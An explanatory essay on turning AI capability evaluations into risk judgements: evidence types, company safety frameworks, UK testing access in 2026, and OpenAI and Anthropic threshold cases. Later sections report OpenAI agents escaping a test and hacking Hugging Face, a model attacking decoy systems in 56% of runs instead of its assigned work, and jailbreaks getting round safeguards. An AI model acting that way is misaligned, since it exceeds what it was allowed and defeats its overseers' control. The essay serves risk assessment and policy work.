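# From AI capability evaluations to real-world risk, and what a shared risk framework should contain

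## From a test score to a real harm

Developers of advanced AI models, and some government institutes, test those models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a beginner grow a pathogen. A test of what an AI model or system can do is called a capability evaluation, and decisions about release depend partly on the results. In 2025 several large developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes those cases.

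A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, but not how likely an attack is or how many casualties it would cause. Much of the disagreement over how to use these tests comes from that gap.

### The basic terms

A harm is an injury to people or damage to things they depend on, such as deaths, illness, stolen money, or a hospital whose computers stop working. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, including a dangerous ability in an AI model. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A loaded gun in a locked safe is a serious hazard but a small risk as long as the lock holds.

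Standards define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) general standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it more narrowly as the probability and severity of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prioritize the Guide 51 definition for the most capable general-purpose models because, they argue, the main aim there is to protect life and physical integrity.

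Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. If 10 in 100 students complete a laboratory procedure with only the internet to help them, and 25 in 100 complete it with a model as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The figure depends on the baseline, which is the situation chosen for comparison. Students using the same model might do no better than students who had an experienced supervisor in the room.

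Capability thresholds and risk thresholds are easy to confuse. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a chemical or biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on probable or expected harm. In aviation, for example, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents this requirement as an example for AI. AI developers have mostly written capability thresholds.

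### Kinds of evidence

Question benchmarks provide the cheapest evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. Here the tasks are questions, often multiple-choice, that measure what a model knows and how well it can reason through written problems. Because the set stays fixed, anyone can compare two models or follow one developer's models over several years. But these benchmarks don't test whether a model can carry out a task, or whether it could do so while someone tried to stop it.

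Realistic task suites partly fill that gap. The model gets a task, such as repairing a fault in a large program, and the tools a person would use, and a grader checks the finished product. This measures whether the model can keep working on a task over many steps. But the designers have to choose tasks with checkable results, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that real tasks often have fuzzy objectives and outcomes that are hard to measure.

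A simulated environment responds to what the model does. Testers might build a copy of a company's network, hide a piece of information in it, and see whether the model can get in and find it. Such a test can also bring out behaviour that nobody requested, which a list of questions cannot. But the copy may have no security staff watching it, and nothing that happens in it costs anyone money. Ziosi and colleagues add that most assessments still cover one model on its own, although many real systems will involve several AI agents and the people around them.

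In expert red-teaming, specialists or automated systems act as adversaries and change their approach as they learn how the model reacts. They measure the worst behaviour that a skilled attacker can draw out with the time and access available, and they can find problems that no test designer thought of. However, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. According to Bengio and colleagues, the outcome depends on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools that the model can use.

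Uplift studies are trials with human users, whereas the methods above examine only the AI system. Researchers recruit volunteers, give some of them the model and the others only the internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Of all these methods, this comes closest to measuring how much a model would help a novice cause harm. It is also slow and expensive, and because the real task would be illegal and unethical, the volunteers do a harmless substitute, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues report that early trials on biological weapons found small effects or none, generally without statistical significance, while a later trial, using a model with its safeguards off, found substantial help on substitute tasks. The samples were small, and the volunteers may not have resembled the people likely to attempt an attack.

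Incident reports record what has already gone wrong outside the laboratory, and no test can replace them as evidence of harm. But they leave out whatever nobody noticed or chose to report, and the public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports. Nor can they cover a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Even when harm is reported, the reports seldom establish whether it would have happened without AI. A rise in cyberattacks, for example, may have other causes.

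### What must hold before anyone is harmed

An AI model might answer laboratory troubleshooting questions as well as specialists do. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the model has to work out the cause or the remedy. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar real case, a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

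Saying that a model performs "as well as specialists" can mislead, because it ranks the model against experts without showing how many questions anyone got right. If specialists miss most of the questions on a very hard test, a model could outscore nearly all of them and still be wrong more often than right. A novice who relied on its advice would then have no easy way to tell the good answers from the bad.

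Even if the score is sound and the model's advice is good, six further conditions must hold before the model contributes to a deliberate outbreak.

| Condition | Evidence that bears on it | Does the troubleshooting score bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person intends mass harm | Intelligence work, the record of past attacks | No |
| That person has access to the model | Release conditions, checks on users | No |
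| The safeguards fail | Red-teaming, tests of refusals | No |
| The person obtains materials and equipment | Controls on sales, checks on DNA orders | Hardly |
| The person has the practical skill | Trials with human users | In part |
| Public defences fail | Disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments | No |

The score is most informative about practical skill. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people usually learn at the bench and rarely write down, and Bengio and colleagues treat the virology result as a sign that models can supply some of it. But the writer of a test question has already chosen which facts to include, while a beginner with a failed culture has to notice those facts and then carry out the remedy by hand. Experts disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices.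 Others think that access to a model already makes the work somewhat easier than the internet alone does.

Safeguards need their own tests. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's model, Beam, refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and types of harm, and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. How reassuring the 88.9% figure should be depends on how the model is released. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can vet customers, filter answers and close accounts. But anyone can download Beam's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, and users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

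Risk also depends on access to materials and on public defences, both of which are separate from the model. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks. If a country tightened both, the risk from an existing model would fall without any change in its test scores. Relaxing them could likewise raise the risk while the scores stayed the same.

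Wisakanto and colleagues, whose work Murray and colleagues review, compress the chain into one line:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The upright bar means "given that", so the middle term is the probability that somebody misuses the ability, given that the model has it. The troubleshooting score is evidence about the first term. If evaluators start with even odds that the model has the ability and testing makes them certain, the first term goes from 0.5 to 1 and the product doubles. But if their guesses at the other two terms could each be ten times too high or too low, the product could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Better testing of the model would not narrow that range by much.

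Scores still matter, because the later terms can move with the first. A more capable model may tempt more people to try to cause harm and help them get further. Murray and colleagues also warn that an ability that looks tolerable alone may not be tolerable when the model has another ability to combine with it. The chain also differs between dangers. An attack on a computer network needs no regulated materials or laboratory skill, so a strong result in a realistic cyber test is probably closer to harm than a strong result on biology questions. If the danger is that an AI system escapes its operators' control, the chain need not include a person with bad intent.

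### Where testing sits in risk management

Older industries deal with the gap between hazard and harm through risk management, a series of steps for finding risks and reducing them to an acceptable level. ISO 31000, *Risk management*, gives general guidelines that any organisation can tailor to any type of risk. A revision had reached the committee-draft stage by March 2026. Ziosi and colleagues adapt the process to AI in five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

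In the laboratory example, the developer would start with planning, where it decides which model and uses to consider, including the misuses it can foresee, and how much risk it will accept. In identification, it produces risk scenarios, which are defined sequences of events that lead from a source of danger to a harm, such as a novice growing a pathogen with the model's help. In analysis, it gathers evidence on each scenario and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. In risk evaluation, it compares those estimates with the limits it set during planning. If the risk is too high, the developer moves to mitigation, where it might remove dangerous material from the training data, add filters or restrict who can use the model. It then repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable or it cancels the release.

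"Evaluation" has two meanings. In ISO's scheme, it is the comparison of a risk with a limit. AI developers use the word for a test of a model, which belongs one stage earlier in ISO's scheme, in analysis, as one source of information among several. Ziosi and colleagues place capability assessments in the analysis stage and say that they cannot express risk on their own. They also find little guidance on how to combine the results with the other evidence.

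In practice, developers often test for an ability, check the result against a capability threshold and decide on safeguards without explicitly estimating how likely or how large the harm would be. Murray and colleagues object that capabilities are "only the source of risk". A defender of this approach can reply that such estimates would be guesses, and that a developer with a finished model has to make a decision.

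There are three views on how to use capability test scores. The first is that a capability threshold should trigger action by itself, so when a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer applies the matching safeguards or stops. The second, the expected-harm view, is that developers should estimate the probability and size of the harm, using test scores as one input, and compare the estimate with a risk threshold. The third, held by sceptics of current testing, is that the tests are too weak to decide a release under either rule.

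## Why evaluation is voluntary and hard to compare

Each developer largely decides for itself which of these views to follow, which tests to run and what to publish. It sets out these choices in a company safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. A few developers wrote such frameworks in 2023, and most of the others followed after a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

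### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

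AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it, explain how the company chose them, and give examples of intolerable situations. The company would also check how close its models were to the thresholds. If it could not keep a model's risk below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model.

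Companies kept a lot of freedom in how they did this. They could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place, or some other factor. A signatory could therefore follow either the capability-threshold view or the expected-harm view and still keep its promise. Signatories promised to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate". They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the benefit to society. The text sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

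Supporters hoped that common standards would follow. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of these standards and to help the public judge individual companies. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher, said that thresholds needed to be "interoperable". As the summit closed, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024).

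Two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) still found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. It treats a common minimum threshold as something yet to be built.

### What the companies wrote

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve of the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each one contains.

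| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
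| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | None |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The least common element is capability elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model's best performance in a test. Without it, a model may score low on a task because the testers did too little to draw out its ability.

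The twelve companies in the comparison include only ten of the original 16 Seoul signatories, along with Magic and NVIDIA. The other six signatories are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on a device.

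Anterola and colleagues still relied on METR's count in July 2026, although at least one framework had changed by then. METR had counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which listed cyber operations among its subjects. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that category, so although Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, it has no threshold that would commit it to act on the results.

Counting elements also doesn't show how much each one commits a company to. xAI's framework describes numerical thresholds that the company "may utilize". Microsoft uses verbal levels from low to critical. The frameworks cover different dangers too. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions).

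*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the content of twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had done what it promised. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%. The scores depend partly on how demanding the graders are, but the 54% counts only practices that some company has already adopted, which is good evidence that the typical framework could be better.

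Some companies also fell short of the promise to explain their thresholds. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), reviewers noted that OpenAI had not described how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind said it based its thresholds on "ongoing analysis" but did not give the details.

### One risk, different tests

Most companies plan to test before deployment, and many also test during training and after release. They publish results in a system card, a document that comes out with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. Anterola and colleagues report that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for others to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

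Outside testing comes from independent organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and from government institutes, the largest of which is the UK's AI Security Institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its government funding at £360 million, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million for the year. The British institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. But testers choose which tasks to run in Inspect, so two organisations can both use it and still produce results that aren't comparable.

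Developers can test for biological risk in very different ways. METR describes three tests that Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025: uplift trials with novices, a measure of how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of biology questions. OpenAI had rated two of its earlier models, o1-preview and o1-mini, "medium" risk because they could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats. Since Anthropic's uplift trials measured help for novices and OpenAI reported help for experts, the two findings can't establish which developer's models were more dangerous.

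Cyber tests from 2026 show why comparing AI models requires running them through the same test. In April the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. It then built harder simulations, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, never did. Those three results are comparable because one tester put all three models through the same simulation. If Anthropic had reported success on a network like The Last Ones and OpenAI success on one like Zero Energy, both could have written that their model "compromised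 a simulated company network", and readers could not have known that OpenAI's test was harder.

Whether testers leave a model's safeguards on matters as much as which simulation they use. The institute ran the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its results show what an attacker could do after getting past them. Reflection AI's refusal rate for Beam, by contrast, is for a model with its safeguards working. Neither result can be converted into the other. A model that refuses nearly everything could still be extremely dangerous if an attacker found a way around the refusals.

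The number of runs can reverse a finding. Suppose a model breaks into a network in one attempt out of five, on average. A developer that runs the test once has an 80% chance of seeing the model fail, while one that runs it ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The first could truthfully report that the model did not solve the task, and the second that it did. A report that a model succeeded in "every completed run" is also hard to interpret without the number of runs, since it could mean three successes or 50.

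Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's abilities. One tester might give a model a few minutes and basic tools, while another might give a different model several days, specialist software and a chance to learn from its failures. If the second model scores higher, some of the gap may come from the model and some from the extra help. A reader can separate them only if both testers describe what they did.

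### Why practice has stayed fragmented

Evaluation is voluntary and hard to compare partly because nobody has settled on a method. The Seoul text let companies choose among several kinds of threshold, and Microsoft defends its verbal thresholds as flexible while understanding of these risks is still developing. This argument has some merit. If governments had made The Last Ones a compulsory test in April 2026, they would have needed a harder one within months. But the need for new tests doesn't explain why developers could not all report the same facts about whichever tests they use, such as the number of runs and whether the safeguards were on.

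Developers also control access to their models. An outside evaluator needs the model before release, enough time with it and, for some tests, a version without safeguards. Normally only the developer can supply these. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill. The problem is greater for models that a company uses only internally. On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British Prime Minister about the automation of AI research. According to a summary of the letter by Inc. Russia (2026), companies increasingly use their most powerful models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers may learn what those models can do only after a long delay.

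Developers keep evaluation details secret for both commercial and security reasons. A developer may not want rivals to see how it tests or how well its model does. A detailed set of questions about growing a pathogen could help an attacker, and once questions are public, a model may be trained on them and score well from memory. The Seoul text provides for companies to share the details they can't publish with their home governments or another trusted body. This helps the officials who receive the details, but not members of the public who want to compare two system cards.

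Governments also withhold information. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. It later described the problem as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the two sides negotiated privately for the next eighteen days. Outside researchers could not judge whether the finding justified the order. The head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute said the restrictions had unsettled the national institutes (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Delegates at a meeting in Seoul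 asked for access to the relevant US information before any similar action.

Competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it is stricter than its rivals. If a developer delays a model for two months to build safeguards while a rival with a looser threshold releases a similar model immediately, the first developer loses customers and the dangerous ability becomes available anyway. Anterola and colleagues collect the companies' statements on this problem. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind writes that its framework will reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI uses marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, so its assessment depends partly on what other developers do.

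Anterola and colleagues warn that these pressures could produce a race to the bottom. When nobody can compare or audit thresholds, a company can loosen its own and still claim to meet the same commitments as its competitors. This argument about incentives does not establish that any company weakened a threshold because of a rival, but it explains why a company might support a common minimum threshold while refusing to adopt a strict one alone.

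Finally, governments chose voluntary agreements. Laws and codes in California and the European Union now call for published thresholds, but they largely leave developers to define them. Britain has relied on cooperation. None of the major developers is based there, so it would have to enforce compulsory testing mainly against foreign companies. British politicians have begun to question the approach. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

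### The UK institute's access in 2026

For most of 2026 the British arrangement worked well. In April the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June a government minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also examined Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

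Anthropic launched the next version of Mythos, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a *Financial Times* report that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did have access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had the model. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Without its own pre-release results for Mythos 5.1, Britain could not compare the two models on the same simulated network before they came out.

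Later that month the difficulty spread beyond one company. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that ITPro asked both companies whether they had held these models back and received no reply before publication. A US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. The US had a security reason to go first, since a model that can break into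 networks could expose weaknesses in American systems, but the institute cannot warn British hospitals or banks about a model it has not seen.

The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Narayan had lobbied for the change. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", a remark also reported by The Indian Express.

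The institute lost and regained its access within a few weeks, although neither British law nor its competence as a tester had changed. A company's decision shut it out of one model and a foreign government's request put its access to others in doubt, and it had no right to appeal either.

Britain has since kept to the voluntary approach. At the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks.

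## The case for acting on capability thresholds

Supporters of capability thresholds want each developer to decide in advance what it will do if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. The developer promises that "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place", and delays the model if the safeguards are not ready. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a primer on these if-then commitments by an author who had helped develop the idea.

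The main example there is a model whose advice could give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store the model's weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

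### Why ability and not probability

Testers can observe a model's ability before anyone is hurt by it. For example, they can ask the model to troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure or break into a well-protected computer. There is no comparable test for the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic, and there are too few past cases to calculate it from.

Suppose two advisers disagree about a model that might help someone start an outbreak that kills a million people. One puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year and the other at 1 in 1,000,000, so the expected deaths are either 1,000 a year or one. If the developer's limit is 100 expected deaths a year, the advisers will recommend opposite decisions, and no experiment will settle their disagreement soon. But they could still agree on whether novices who used the model did better in the laboratory than novices who didn't.

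*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. Risk thresholds measure risk directly, but developers struggle to apply them reliably because future risks are so complex and uncertain. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger. The Forum places capability thresholds between the two, and they have become the most common kind for cyber risk. The Forum's members have an interest in a rule they can apply themselves, but their point about measurement holds regardless.

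If-then commitments can also win support from people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who doubts that a model will ever be able to help a novice make a weapon can still accept that such a model would need strong safeguards. If that person is right, the commitment is little burden, because it doesn't restrict models without the ability.

The rule still requires some judgement about likelihood. Once a model has the ability, somebody has to pay for the safeguards, and a person who thought an attack almost impossible would have no reason to do so. The Carnegie author concedes that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk. The two advisers would still have to agree that an attack is likely enough to justify the cost, but not on its exact probability.

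### From a threat to a decision

A developer first has to decide which abilities matter through threat modelling, which means working out who might use a model to cause harm and how. In the Forum's account, the developer picks the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on a power grid, and writes scenarios that name the attacker, the weakness exploited and each step of the attack. It then looks for a bottleneck, a step that stops most attackers and that a model might make easier. The capability threshold describes a model that would remove the bottleneck.

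The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) defines three common ways to check a model: relative capability assessments, bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one that the developer has already assessed. The new model can pass if it is less capable than a model judged safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that specific safeguards made safe and will get similar safeguards. This takes little work, since the developer can often use existing benchmarks, but any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one. The Forum also warns that small gains on benchmarks become harder to interpret as models approach a threshold.

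A bottleneck assessment tests for the ability that experts think attackers lack. If the model doesn't have it, the developer can argue that the obstacle would remain even if everyone could use the model. Otherwise, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or run a threat simulation, which covers a large part of an attack from start to finish. For biological weapons, the simulation could be an uplift study in which novices attempt a harmless version of the main steps.

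OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses the bottlenecks to biological weapons for a novice trying to produce a known pathogen. OpenAI supposes that one of the main bottlenecks is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold if it can meaningfully help such a novice. OpenAI uses four sets of questions as early-warning tests, each with a score that it treats as a warning sign. For three of them, that score is roughly the 80th percentile among experts.

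Astra refuses some of the questions because of its safety training, which could make it look less able than it is. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Warning line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Repairing published procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
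| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Repairing unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra scores above the threshold on two of the four tests, and adjusting for refusals adds a third. The adjustment provides a safety margin because it makes OpenAI more likely to overestimate a model's capability than to clear a model that merely declined to answer. OpenAI treated Astra as High based on these three results, although it thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful. It then applied the safeguards for that level, including refusals, blocked answers and account bans.

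The Forum also recommends a margin for time. Users discover better prompts and tools after a release, so a model that fails a test at launch might pass it months later. To allow for this, a developer can set a lower warning line or schedule a retest.

### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice.

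OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required the same three skills: finding advanced ways into a system, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched each skill with a test, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach its threshold on all three. The clearest change was in the simulated networks, where the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models scored nearly the same on the consistency test, at 90% and 87%.

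OpenAI regarded passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an attack. *Model Evaluation*, by the outside security company Irregular, gave further reason for doubt. It reported that the model completed none of the scenarios in the company's own set of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of High ability but applied the safeguards because it could not rule that ability out. It monitored conversations for signs of attack planning and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity.

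OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It had reached that conclusion the night before. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems (those strengthened against attack) without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It could take these steps without first estimating how likely an attack was.

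*Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On this version, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

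Experts also had Astra attack real software, supervising it only for safety and to check its results, without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself. They then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

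These results alone don't settle whether Astra crossed the threshold, because the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems and the detailed results cover one browser and one operating system. Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI cautiously judged from the evidence as a whole that Astra had crossed the threshold.

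OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and added monitors that can stop the model if it appears to act without authorisation. It had also halted some training for two weeks during the summer, but in response to the Hugging Face hack, so the pause isn't evidence that the threshold worked.

### Anthropic's line between CB-1 and CB-2

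Anthropic sorts chemical and biological capabilities into two levels. Its summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

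MCNAIR reviewed the published material and found that the conclusion depended mainly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The model had failed to give them good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or technical advice with the right degree of confidence. According to the same review, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Another group of experts might rate the same answers differently, and outsiders cannot simply rerun the red-teaming.

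Anthropic gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1. It released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as an earlier Fable model. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but below CB-2. It reused the chemical and biological protections of Opus 5 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, much as the Forum's relative assessment allows.

### Whether ability can stand in for risk

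OpenAI's experience gives some support to Murray and colleagues' objection that capabilities are only the source of risk. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company had not rated any model Critical, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the hack, and added decoy systems that a model might attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of runs, while the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a lack of failures in such tests doesn't prove a model reliable. Even so, a threshold based only on ability would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for this danger.

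Thresholds can also cover the wrong attackers. The Forum acknowledges that most thresholds concern help for people with little skill, although skilled, well-resourced groups may be able to do the most harm. Experts may also misjudge which step is the bottleneck. An attacker might use one model for ideas and another for practical details, when an assessment of either model alone would find that it doesn't overcome the bottleneck.

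A defender of capability thresholds can answer that a threshold only has to determine when a developer puts safeguards in place, so it need not describe the whole risk. Those safeguards can cover more than one danger. For example, Astra's Critical rating concerned its ability, but OpenAI responded with protections against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. A developer can also write down several routes to the same harm. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes listing, for each threat, the different combinations of abilities that would make it possible, and counting a model with any one of those combinations as a risk.

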